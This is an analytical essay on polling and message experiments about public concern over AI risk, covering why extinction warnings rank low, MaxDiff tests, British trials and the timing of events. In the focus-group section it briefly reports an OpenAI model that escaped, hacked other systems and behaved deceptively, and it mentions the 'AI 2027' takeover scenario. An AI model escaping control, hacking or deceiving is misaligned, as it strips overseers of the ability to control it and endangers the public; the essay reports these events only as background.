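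Public First's survey a year later put AI ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries, and its fifteen countries included all five that Seismic had surveyed. The large difference from Seismic's result may partly reflect a real change in opinion, but Public First asked about the next five years, and people who don't consider AI a major problem now may well expect it to become one. Its respondents' worries also went beyond everyday harms. Job losses, loss of human control and misuse were among their most common fears, and many described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety.

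Blue Rose Research, the polling firm of the Democratic strategist David Shor, found more direct evidence of a rise. It asked Americans about 39 issues, and AI ranked only 29th, but its importance had grown more over the previous year than that of any other issue, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*. Gizmodo published this before the November 2026 midterms, so that year includes at least the last weeks of 2025. AI seems to have risen fast from near the bottom while still mattering to few people. Blue Rose found that it had overtaken guns, abortion and climate change. In Echelon's July 2026 poll, AI (4%) also ranked above guns and abortion (2% each), but below the environment and climate change (6%).

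Blue Rose connects the rise to money, arguing in its slides, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), that voters see AI and the cost of living as one threat from a system that favors the elite. That may be true, but many of the questions Gizmodo describes were about jobs, prices and corporate profits, so the survey was much better suited to detecting economic resentment than fear of extinction.

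### Why people agree but rank other things first

Some respondents agree with whatever a pollster reads out, which inflates the share who call extinction likely but not the share who rank AI highly, since they can pick only two issues. The effect is probably modest. In Mercer's opt-in survey, about 7% of respondents said yes to nearly everything before screening. If the same share of The Argument's sample had called extinction likely without thinking, about 22% of the remaining respondents would have sincerely thought so, still more than three times the 6% who ranked AI highly. Careless answers would also weaken any measured link between expecting extinction and ranking AI highly, because people who answer at random don't choose their top issues according to their beliefs.

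A larger part of the explanation is that many people seem to form their opinion when the pollster asks. In summer 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. An estimated 9% of the public would name AI, far behind climate change (58%) and nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction (42%), and about level with natural disasters (10%). In 2023, when YouGov let Britons choose up to three threats from a list, about 17% chose AI.

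The open question should have produced the higher figure, because nearly everyone who answered it named three threats, while YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two on average. Climate change did rise, from 38% on YouGov's list to 58%, but AI's share fell by almost half. Rethink Priorities offers two explanations. People may not think of AI unless someone suggests it, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, a fear that goes away when a pollster lists AI. The survey can't show which explanation is right, but either would make AI rare in answers to Gallup's open question too.

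People's estimates of the odds also shift with the format of the question. In April 2023, when Rethink Priorities offered verbal options, an estimated 66% of Americans considered extinction by AI "not at all likely". In June, when it asked for a percentage, only 13% would have answered zero. The June question covered a longer period, up to 2100, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. Someone who finds both "not at all likely" and "15%" reasonable answers doesn't have a firm view, and is unlikely to vote based on it.

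The answers still have some meaning, because a population can answer a question consistently even when most of its members rarely think about it. YouGov's two polls in April 2023 both found 46% concerned about AI ending humanity, although the surrounding questions changed.

Distance in time also matters, at least to people who reject the 2023 statement. One said the danger didn't feel close because Siri couldn't reliably take down text messages. Rethink Priorities was struck that many respondents went from "AI can't do this now" to "we needn't worry about it now" without considering how long preparations might take. Trippenbach and colleagues add that people tend to underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of AI rapidly improving itself feel unrealistic. Psychologists have documented this bias well, but no one has shown that it explains how people rank AI. The Siri comment dates from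 2023, and objections based on what AI can't do should weaken as it improves.

Helplessness is harder to test. People who think nothing can stop AI have little reason to make it a voting issue, however frightened they are. In Blue Rose's research, 57% of Americans said the world was moving too fast for them to keep up, and 79% worried that the government had no plan for AI wiping out whole industries. Many voters also lack a party to follow on AI. In July 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, but agreeing with neither could reflect indifference or ignorance as easily as despair. A proper test, which none of these polls ran, would ask people who expect extinction whether anyone could prevent it and check whether those who say yes rank AI higher.

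Trippenbach and colleagues also propose that people avoid the subject because reminders of death make them anxious and defensive. That alone can't explain why AI ranks low, because people readily name nuclear weapons and climate change as threats to humanity. For nuclear war, the researchers' explanation is that Hiroshima and the Second World War gave people something real to picture. If so, AI ranks low less because people avoid thinking about death than because there has been no comparable AI event.

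The simplest explanation is that people have more urgent problems. Echelon asks about the biggest issue facing the country "today", and Gallup (2026) uses the same word. Dana puts the chance of extinction this century at one in twenty, but her rent is due on Friday, so "cost of living" is a correct answer to the question. AI also had strong competition in 2026, which could push it down the list without making anyone less worried about it. Sanders and Catalini (2026) reported in *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* that in October, about 8 in 10 registered voters wanted Congress to make lowering the cost of living one of its highest priorities, and about 7 in 10 said the same about ending the war with Iran.

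This explanation fits Dana well, but it fits less well for the 27% who told The Argument that extinction was *likely*. Someone who really expected AI to kill their children within twenty years would probably not rank grocery prices above it. So most of those voters must think extinction is far away, think nothing can be done, or not mean "likely" very seriously. The October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll supports the last possibility, since majorities called almost every prediction about AI likely, including some that are hard to reconcile. Loosely held beliefs and the word "today" probably account for most of the gap. Helplessness may account for some of it, but there is no good evidence on how much.

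### How quickly a low-ranked issue can rise

For now, politicians can ignore AI because the public considers it a low priority. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on issues the public doesn't consider important. Congressional staff seem aware that AI is a low priority for voters. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior staffers, only 6% expected AI or data centers to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterms.

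Jain compares AI with abortion before 2022, when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights nationally. Polls had already shown that ending *Roe* was unpopular, but Jain says they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans, which became clear only after it happened. The widely held view that AI could end humanity could likewise have no political effect until an event changes that.

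Surveys do show abortion's importance jumping. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) reports answers to a question that lets people list up to five problems they want the government to work on in the coming year. The share naming abortion or women's rights rose from 2% in 2020, before the ruling, to 16% in 2024, then fell to 4% by December 2025. Gun policy faded even faster. In June 2022, shortly after the elementary school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Gallup (2022) found that 55% of voters called it extremely important to their vote. Four months later, after Congress had passed a new gun law, the figure was 38%.

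A shock can therefore turn a minor issue into a major one, but advocates might have only months to use it. Americans had also argued about abortion and guns for decades and knew where each party stood. On AI, half the country agreed with neither party, so a crisis could make the issue important to voters without making clear what they wanted done.

The kind of crisis would also matter. Sudden mass layoffs could make AI a top public concern without making people think about extinction. Jain sees a hint of this in The Argument's finding that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. This is suggestive at best, because nearly all of those voters work in neither industry.

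Warnings alone do not seem to be enough to make Americans rank AI as a top problem. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 produced the most widely seen extinction warning yet, and senators responded within days. But in Gallup's October poll, still no more than 1% of Americans named any kind of advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

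## Experiments on which warnings move people

In an experiment on 10,800 people, reading about an AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Two later tests compared how well different warnings made people want to act, and warnings about extinction came last in both. Americans favored messages about jobs, while Britons were most willing to act after reading about environmental damage and much less willing after reading about jobs.

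A warning about extinction can make someone dislike AI without moving them to act, for example by signing a petition. The claim that "doomers" turned the public against AI requires only that their warnings frightened people, so the fact that these warnings came last in a test of mobilization is weaker evidence against the claim than it looks.

### Whether catastrophic warnings distract from present harms

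Critics of extinction warnings often argue that these warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. If people can only worry so much, someone who fears superintelligence may worry less about biased software. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to search for a convenient result afterward.

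The researchers showed some participants news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw headlines about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's potential benefits. Participants then answered questions about both catastrophic and immediate risks.

The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that people were still much more concerned about present problems, such as biased decisions and job losses, than about catastrophe.

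The three experiments found no fall in concern about present harms, and they were large enough that a big distraction effect would have been hard to miss. Roughly 3,000 people probably saw each kind of headline across the experiments, and with groups that size, researchers can detect a drop equivalent to about 3 percentage points. Concern about present harms also started high, so it had plenty of room to fall.

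Participants saw only a few headlines in a survey, and people who hear about extinction every day for a year might react differently. Activists who have already picked a side do sometimes dismiss each other's concerns. The finding also doesn't show whether warnings about layoffs change people's fear of catastrophe.

"More worried about present harms" is also ambiguous because people may have been judging either how likely each harm is or how bad it would be, as with YouGov's question about extinction.

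Whether governments and funders get distracted is a separate question, because their budgets are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals but says it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

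*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examined the policy version of the distraction argument and found it largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms had held steady or grown alongside discussion of extinction. This is reassuring but not decisive, since attention to present harms might have grown faster without the competition. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who used to make the distraction argument, has publicly said he was wrong. He thinks AI safety and AI ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's work, though they are generally unwilling to work together.

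The individual result is the relevant one for public opinion, and it fits the polls. Between March and June 2025, YouGov recorded a 6-point rise in concern about extinction and 5-point rises in several everyday worries. If more worry about one risk meant less about another, some of those numbers should have fallen. Warnings about catastrophic and everyday risks could therefore both have raised public concern, though the experiment can't show that either did.

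### How the American test ranked messages

On October 20 and 21, 2025, the Seismic Foundation tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to learn which would get people to do something about AI, such as sign a petition or write to a politician. The test, described by Trippenbach and colleagues, included three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

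The survey used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. Each respondent saw a given message about three times, and each message appeared roughly 3,500 times across the whole sample.

MaxDiff forces people to choose between messages, whereas in an ordinary poll someone can say that all 18 are very convincing, and the pollster learns nothing about which is best. It also gives no advantage to messages that attract automatic agreement, because respondents aren't asked whether they agree. Respondents who click at random push every score toward the middle without favoring any theme, which is useful here because Seismic recruited its sample online through five commercial panels.

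Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also did very well and were the most consistent, with little difference between the best and worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. People were more likely to pick inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest.

Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could pull down a theme's average, and this seems to have happened to mental health. One of its messages was a line from someone who said AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, mental health averaged zero, meaning people picked its other two messages as best about as often as worst. Existential risk's last place also partly reflects the particular messages tested. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could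 test only a tiny share of the possible messages.

The wording of a catastrophic message can matter. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reported an earlier experiment with short stories about AI's dangers. It suggested that vivid stories can work well, particularly if they show the risk through a person's experience. However, the therapist message failed even though it told a personal story.

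The results by age and politics are more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the results section it ranked worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Young adults were also the age group most afraid of extinction in YouGov's 2023 poll. However, Seismic's sample probably included little more than 100 people aged 18 to 24, and fourth of six is still in the bottom half.

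People aged 65 and over who had adult children responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs. Most are presumably retired or close to it, so they were probably thinking of their families or the country rather than their own pay. This fits the polls in which people worried much more about jobs nationally than about their own.

### Why last place does not mean no effect

MaxDiff scores measure how compelling a message is relative to the others shown, so a message can score low and still move people. Suppose Dana, the bookkeeper, sees four messages about AI: it will take jobs, hurt children, help terrorists build weapons, or end humanity. All four make her want to write to her representative, but she has to call one the least compelling, and she picks extinction.

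A simple MaxDiff score is the share of times people pick a message as best minus the share of times they pick it as worst. In a hypothetical example, everyone in two towns ranks four messages in the same order, and researchers run a separate trial to measure how many more people sign a petition after reading each one.

| Message | Extra signers per 100 readers, Town A | Extra signers per 100 readers, Town B | MaxDiff score in both towns |
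|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 12 | 12 | +1 |
| Children | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Weapons | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Extinction | 9 | −5 | −1 |

In Town A, the extinction message works three-quarters as well as the jobs message, and a campaigner could reasonably use either. In Town B, it puts people off signing. The MaxDiff scores are identical because they record only the order. (Real scores are less extreme, since people disagree with each other.)

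The scores must also add up to zero, because every question produces one "best" and one "worst". Some messages will therefore get negative scores even if all of them are persuasive. A message's score also depends on which others it is compared with. If the researchers replaced the messages about jobs and children with two unpersuasive ones, the extinction message would rank higher without being any more convincing.

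In Trippenbach and colleagues' test, people found existential risk messages less compelling than the alternatives. That result doesn't justify calling the messages "ineffective", as the researchers do. To show that the messages had no effect, they would have needed a comparison group that read nothing about extinction and some measure of what people did afterward. Hoes and Gilardi did compare people who had read different headlines, and the catastrophic ones clearly had an effect, at least on concern.

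MaxDiff also relies on people predicting their own behavior. Dana may believe a message about jobs would get her to write to her representative, but then not write.

### Environmental harm in the British trial

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, tried to get closer to actual behavior by measuring people's willingness to act after reading about AI's harms. Its trial, from March 2026, used 3,467 British adults and eleven arguments, on harms ranging from environmental damage and job losses to surveillance, biased algorithms and human extinction. The researchers assigned the arguments at random and registered their plans in advance.

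| Harm | Score for willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

These numbers are points on an index, not percentages of people. Their order is fairly easy to interpret, but the distances between them are harder. If zero on the index represents people who read no argument, the extinction argument had about a seventh as much effect as the environmental one. If zero means something else, we can infer very little from the ratio.

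The trial also offered people a real petition for AI regulation, and over a quarter signed it. A signature is better evidence than a promise to act, which is the trial's main advantage over Seismic's test. But the total includes people who read very different arguments, so it doesn't show which argument led people to sign. Regulation was already popular, so some people would presumably have signed without reading any argument.

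Differences between arguments ranked next to each other may also be unreliable. If each person read one argument, each group had about 315 people. With a quarter of people signing, two groups' signing rates would have to differ by about 7 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The gap between first and last place on the index is wide enough to be probably real, but the exact order in the middle is less certain.

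Anger was the only emotion that predicted action; fear and anxiety did not, according to the lab's own account, ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*. This could help explain why warnings about extinction did badly, since they are more likely to frighten people than to make them angry. A higher electricity bill, by contrast, has a company behind it that people can be angry at.

But the researchers randomly assigned the arguments, not the emotions, so anger may not have caused people to sign. Someone who has spent a year fighting a data center on his street might read about AI's use of water, get angry and sign the petition. His year of campaigning would explain both the anger and the signature, and making a calmer person angry might not lead them to sign. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* also describes evidence that outrage helps petitions circulate but doesn't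 always get people to sign them.

If anger causes action, extinction warnings that blame someone should prompt more action than abstract ones. Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which blamed two companies, spread very widely, but it is only one case. Social Change Lab's trial did not test whether blame makes warnings more effective.

The trial also linked action to concern for other people and to harm happening now rather than later. But making a danger sound closer may not be enough. In a March 2024 experiment, the political scientists Menon and Zhang gave randomly chosen groups of Americans different dates for when AI would threaten jobs. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that people who read that the threat was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those given distant dates, and did not demand new policies. Even the imminent threat was still a forecast,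 whereas some data centers are already running.

### Why jobs led in one test and not the other

The easiest explanation is that Seismic's six themes in the American test didn't include environmental harm, the argument that won in Britain, so jobs weren't tested against it. This can't be the whole explanation, because jobs ranked well below second in Britain, and leaving out environmental harm would not have put them first.

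A better explanation is that the two tests measured different things. Seismic asked people to compare messages and say which would move them most, while Social Change Lab gave people an argument and then measured how willing they were to act. People tend to call a message compelling when it concerns something they already care about, and ZNetwork reports that jobs are the AI harm people mention most often unprompted. But people can care about a problem without believing that a petition will fix it.

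Seismic's own focus groups support this. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own work with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone who thinks that way could pick a jobs message as most compelling whenever one appeared, yet respond by retraining instead of taking political action. Environmental damage is harder to deal with alone, so people who are upset about it have more reason to turn to petitions and politicians.

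Country and timing may matter too. Trippenbach and colleagues think inflation and the cost of living in the United States probably raised the score for jobs. Their test also came two months after the lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, and focus-group participants repeatedly brought up his case and that of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who also died by suicide. Social Change Lab also saw angry comments about child safety surge in the week when the scandal over people using the chatbot Grok to create fake nude images peaked. Social Change Lab's list of harms included relationships but had no separate argument about children and AI companions, so its score of 38 for relationships doesn't contradict Seismic's strong result for children.

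The two tests differed in all of these ways at once, so there is no good way to tell how much each difference contributed. Testing Seismic's messages with Social Change Lab's design in both countries would answer most of that question. In its original funding proposal on Manifund, a site where projects seek donations, the lab planned experiments in both the United States and Britain.

Although the experiments disagree about how well warnings about jobs work, those warnings beat warnings about extinction in both countries. This was true whether researchers asked people to compare short messages or measured their willingness to act, so the weak result for extinction is unlikely to be an accident of one method.

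### Which catastrophes people take seriously

Warnings about extinction did badly in both tests, but not all warnings about catastrophe did. Seismic's messages about weapons of mass destruction, which are also a catastrophic risk, beat those about inequality and mental health. The weapons messages did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security helped, which seems likely, but the result also means that people will respond to the prospect of mass death if they can see how it would happen.

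Social Change Lab found that reading about AI in warfare raised people's concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. People already know that weapons kill, so an argument about AI weapons makes clear how software could kill people, which a bare extinction warning leaves unexplained.

The message-testing firm Engagious saw the same problem in its American focus groups in the summer of 2026, and may have found one way around it. In July, the firm told participants to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the escaped OpenAI model, which had also hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks had sounded like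 conjecture in July, but now they seemed plausible.

These were small groups, and the August script differed in other ways. For instance, it admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have disarmed some skeptics. So the comparison is suggestive, but it isn't a proper experiment. If Engagious is right, though, the low scores for extinction may already be out of date, because Seismic and Social Change Lab both ran their tests before the incident.

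People who warned of extinction in 2025 could cite expert opinion and arguments about the future, but no comparable incident. The focus groups found this version of the warning weakest.

### Who ran the tests

Hoes and Gilardi are political scientists at the University of Zurich. The other two tests came from organizations looking for messages that would mobilize people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the Seismic Foundation as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. Trippenbach and colleagues recommended that campaigners begin with everyday harms, a strategy the foundation is well placed to carry out.

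Social Change Lab had also taken a position before its trial. In an article in Waging Nonviolence (2025), it listed the ingredients of a successful movement, beginning with grievances, and said that "the most obvious ingredient is anger". Its trial then found that anger predicted action. The lab had promised advice for AI campaigners and their funders in its funding proposal, and its recent donors included the Climate Emergency Fund. Environmental harm ranked first in the trial, and in its article about the results the lab urged climate organizers and funders to take notice.

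None of this shows that either organization distorted its results. Registering a trial in advance limits how far researchers can do that, and people who worry about AI safety would presumably have been happy to learn that extinction warnings work. The bigger risk is that a team that expects the extinction warning to fail may unintentionally write a weak version of it. The comparison would be fairer if independent researchers ran it and let people worried about each harm write their own best argument.

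### From a survey to the whole country

A warning's effect on national opinion also depends on how many people it reaches, which these experiments didn't measure.

$$\text{national change} = \text{change among people reached} \times \text{share of the public reached}$$

Suppose a frightening article about extinction raises concern by 10 points among its readers, and 5% of Americans read it. National concern would then rise by half a point, which is too small for an ordinary poll to detect. To produce the 6-point rise in fear of extinction that YouGov recorded in the spring of 2025, the same article would have to reach 60% of the country, and its effect would have to last until the poll was taken.

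A weak warning that everyone hears can therefore affect public concern more than a strong one that few people hear. This weakens the case for both explanations. Environmental harm may be the best argument for getting Britons to act, but very few people mentioned the environment when Civiqs asked Americans in 2025 why AI was unsafe. A few very widely read warnings about extinction could still have made the public more nervous, even if extinction is a poor argument for recruiting campaigners.

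Hoes and Gilardi's main results are about concern over particular risks, and the other two tests were about action. The experiments therefore also don't show whether a warning about extinction, or about jobs, makes someone more negative about AI as a whole, which is the attitude the national polls track. Both Lehane's complaint about "doomers" and the rival claim about layoffs and electricity bills depend on that effect.

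## What the timing of events says about causes

The best-known AI events of late 2025 happened too late to explain why Americans became more pessimistic about AI that year. YouGov had recorded its entire 13-point rise in pessimism by the end of June. The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the public statement on superintelligence and the autumn elections came between late August and November. Two prominent warnings came in the spring, one about catastrophe and one about jobs, but neither fits very well with polls from around the same time.

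### Events and polls in order

A cause has to come before its effect, so dates can rule out an explanation. They are much less useful for confirming one, because many other things happened in the same months.

The table lists six events of 2025 beside the polls, along with Donald Trump's return to the presidency, which matters for party politics. AI Futures Project's *Our first project* describes "AI 2027" as a scenario in which AI automates its own development. One ending is an AI takeover, and another is a rough sort of utopia. Antoine Buteau, who summarized the scenario, dates it to April 3. MarketingProfs is the source for both the dates of YouGov's first poll and its result on extinction. In YouGov's results, "negative" is the share of people who expect AI to have negative effects on society, and "extinction" is the share concerned that AI could end the human race.

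| Date | Event | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 27–Dec 3, 2024 | | YouGov: 34% negative, 36% extinction |
| Jan 20, 2025 | Trump takes office | |
| March | | YouGov: 40% negative, 37% extinction |
| April 3 | "AI 2027" | |
| Late April | | YouGov: 41% negative. Civiqs: 43% say AI's impact on the world is negative |
| May 28 | Dario Amodei's warning about white-collar jobs | |
| June 9–15 | | Pew: 50% more concerned than excited |
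| June 27–30 | | YouGov: 47% negative, 43% extinction |
| Aug 26 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI | |
| Aug 27 | | Civiqs: 49% say AI's impact on the world is negative |
| Sept 16 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | |
| Oct 22 | Superintelligence statement | |
| Nov 4 | State elections in which electricity prices featured | |
| Jan 2026 | | YouGov: 49% negative |

### What came too late

The Raine family filed their lawsuit on August 26, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), eight weeks after YouGov finished its June poll. Their son had died in April, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025), but the wider public learned about his conversations with ChatGPT from the lawsuit.

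Two other surveys also recorded a rise before then. Civiqs's daily trend rose from 43% in late April to the 49% it reported in August. Some of that rise came from people making up their minds, since the unsure share fell from 35% to 30%. But the negative share also rose among people who called AI's impact either positive or negative, from about 68% to 73%. The Raines' lawsuit can have had almost no effect on the result, because Civiqs was interviewing only about 89 people a day and stopped collecting answers for its report the day after they sued.

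The other survey is the University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker at USC* (2025). Its respondents were much more positive about AI than YouGov's, but the share with negative views still rose from 22% to 28%, apparently between November 2024 and July 2025.

Concern among people under 30 rose 8 points between Pew's surveys of August 2024 and June 2025, so the later lawsuit, book, statement and elections can't explain that rise either.

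The later events also can't explain much national change, because YouGov's negative share hardly moved between June and the following January. The autumn's events may have stopped opinion from recovering as it had in 2024, but there is no way to check. Young adults did keep growing more negative in those months, but the dates can't show which event, if any, affected them.

### Two warnings that came in time

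"AI 2027" had already set off plenty of debate by April 15, when Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) discussed it on a podcast, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*. But YouGov's negative share was 40% in March and 41% in late April, so if the scenario frightened the public, it took more than three weeks to do so. It could have spread slowly and contributed to the rise by June, but a 71-page forecast, or even a summary of one, seems unlikely to have reached most Americans.

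Amodei's warning fits the dates better, but worries about jobs did not grow, as they should have if the warning had made people more pessimistic. In an interview Axios published on May 28, he said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. YouGov's figure rose from 41% to 47% between late April and late June. In the same June poll, however, workers were no more worried about their own jobs than a year earlier, and fewer expected AI to reduce jobs in their industry. The University of South Carolina also found that fears of AI replacing jobs had eased slightly while negative views of AI grew.

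This evidence isn't decisive. YouGov's result on jobs by industry was probably unusually low, and Fathom found that by September more people expected significant national job losses. But Quinnipiac had already found 56% of Americans expecting fewer jobs in early April, seven weeks before Amodei spoke. If his warning did raise concern, it did so as a forecast. In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment (Fortune, 2026).

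Neither warning can explain the first part of the rise YouGov measured, because both came later. Between December and March, the negative share rose by 6 points, while fear of extinction rose by only 1 point, from 36% to 37%. People seem to have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on society without becoming much more afraid that it would kill everyone. The two worries then rose together between March and June. With samples this small, the polls could have missed a rise of a few points in fear of extinction over the winter, and the December sample may have been unusually friendly to AI. Still, this is the best evidence from timing against the idea that extinction warnings started the turn against AI in 2025.

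Daily polling could better detect the effect of a single event. Civiqs interviews about 1,250 people every two weeks, which gives a margin of error of roughly 2.8 points, or 4 points for the change between one two-week period and the next. If Amodei's interview had raised the negative share by 5 points within days, Civiqs might have detected it by comparing the two weeks before May 28 with the two weeks after. Its report doesn't allow that comparison because it gives only the first and last values of the trend.

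Extinction warnings are a more plausible cause of the rise in concern in 2023. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows that the 14-point rise occurred between the surveys of December 12–18, 2022 and July 31–August 6, 2023. ChatGPT had been out for about two weeks when the December survey began, so its release alone had not yet alarmed people. The months between the surveys included the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. During the same months, millions of people first tried a chatbot, and newspapers ran many stories about cheating, layoffs and fake images. The dates fit either explanation, though the age pattern of the rise, as explained earlier, counts against extinction warnings.

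### What people searched for

Search data can show what caught people's attention from week to week, which polls usually can't. Trippenbach and colleagues compared worldwide Google searches for three phrases between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout. They peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, and barely changed during the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain that November.

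Searches for "AI suicide" peaked in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025. The researchers match these peaks to news coverage of the deaths of a Belgian man, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, respectively. The last peak matters most to their argument because searches for "AI regulation", which had been near zero for years, rose at the same time. They conclude that the story of one teenager's death raised public interest in regulating AI after years of warnings about extinction had failed to.

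That may be right, but searches for "AI extinction" had a smaller peak at the same time, and it's hard to see why reading about a suicide would make someone look up human extinction. Perhaps the coverage made people curious about the dangers of AI in general, or perhaps something unrelated increased all three kinds of search. The dates are also a little imprecise. The researchers date the suicide stories to late August in their text, but a caption dates the extinction peak to mid-August, which would be before the Raines sued.

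Google warns against reading too much into these charts. It takes a sample of searches, divides each term's count by all searches in that place and period, and scales the results from 0 to 100, so they show relative interest and not the number of people. Terms with few searches appear as zero, and Google adds random noise that is most visible for those terms. A huge peak for one phrase also makes anything else plotted on the same scale look flat. People may still have been interested in "AI regulation" when its value was near zero, because that value only means that searches for it were rare compared with searches for "AI suicide" at their peak.

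Searches are also a poor guide to opinion. Coverage of Sewell Setzer's death produced a peak in searches in October 2024, but about a month later YouGov recorded its lowest share of Americans expecting AI to be bad for society. A story can make many people curious without changing what most of the country thinks, and this may also have happened when searches peaked in August 2025. Either way, that peak came after the national rise in concern.

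### Party politics

Partisanship also affected concern about AI, separately from catastrophic or everyday worries. Republicans used to be more concerned than Democrats, but by 2025 they no longer were. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited in June 2025, down 9 points since 2023. Among Democrats, the share rose from 46% to 51% over the same period. These shifts nearly canceled out, which is another reason Pew's national figure changed so little.

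The most likely reason is the change of president. Trump's administration promoted AI, and people tend to think better of a policy when their own side is running it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in confidence about AI. The table shows the share of people with little or no confidence in each institution.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
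|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Democrats' distrust of the government on AI rose by 20 points between a survey under Joe Biden and one under Donald Trump. The change of president probably had something to do with that. Opinions of AI companies also split by party, even though the companies hadn't changed hands. The Washington Times (2026) reported on an Axios Harris poll that found Republicans and Democrats had similar views of AI companies in 2024 and very different ones by 2026.

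But Trump's return can't account for most of the rise in Democrats' concern. It rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% by the summer of 2023, while Biden was president, and then to 51% by 2025. Some of the Republicans' 9-point fall may also have happened before Trump returned to office.

Party politics also doesn't easily explain a national rise. The first 6 points of YouGov's increase came between December and March, a period that included Trump's inauguration, so the timing is suggestive. But if Democrats are about half the country and Republicans didn't move, Democrats would have had to become 12 points more negative in three months to produce that increase. If Republicans were warming to AI, Democrats would have had to move even further. Pew found Democrats only 5 points more concerned after two years.

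If party explained why young and middle-aged people moved in opposite directions, young adults should have become more concerned, because they lean Democratic. Suppose 60% of people under 30 are Democrats and 40% are Republicans, people aged 50 to 64 are the reverse, and everyone moved as their party did between 2023 and 2025.

$$\text{Under 30: } 0.6 \times 5 - 0.4 \times 9 = -0.6 \qquad \text{50–64: } 0.4 \times 5 - 0.6 \times 9 = -3.4$$

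Party would then open a gap of about 3 points between the age groups. The actual gap was 12 points, because concern rose by 5 among the young and fell by 7 among people aged 50 to 64. So party might explain a quarter of the difference, and something else made young adults turn against AI. (This assumes that young Democrats moved no more than older ones. Figures by both age and party would settle it.)

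### Personal use of AI

Many more people were using AI by 2025. The share of Americans who told Pew they had used ChatGPT rose from 23% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. In 2026, when the question was worded slightly differently, 44% said they used it. Perhaps people became concerned about AI because they tried it and didn't like it.

The people who use AI most also like it most, though. Civiqs found that 72% of daily users called AI a good thing and 12% called it bad. Among people who never used it in their personal lives, 22% called it good and 55% bad. Civiqs says its polling can't show whether using AI makes people like it, liking it makes them use it, or something else explains both.

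If using AI made people like it, its wider use should have made the country less negative about it. Among monthly users, 31% called AI bad, 24 points fewer than among non-users. If the extra 11% of Americans who had tried ChatGPT by 2025 had all moved from the non-users' views to the monthly users', the national share calling AI bad would have fallen by about 2.6 points. Instead, it rose by 4 points in Civiqs' tracking that summer. Either new users kept their old opinions, or something else increased negative views by more than AI use reduced them.

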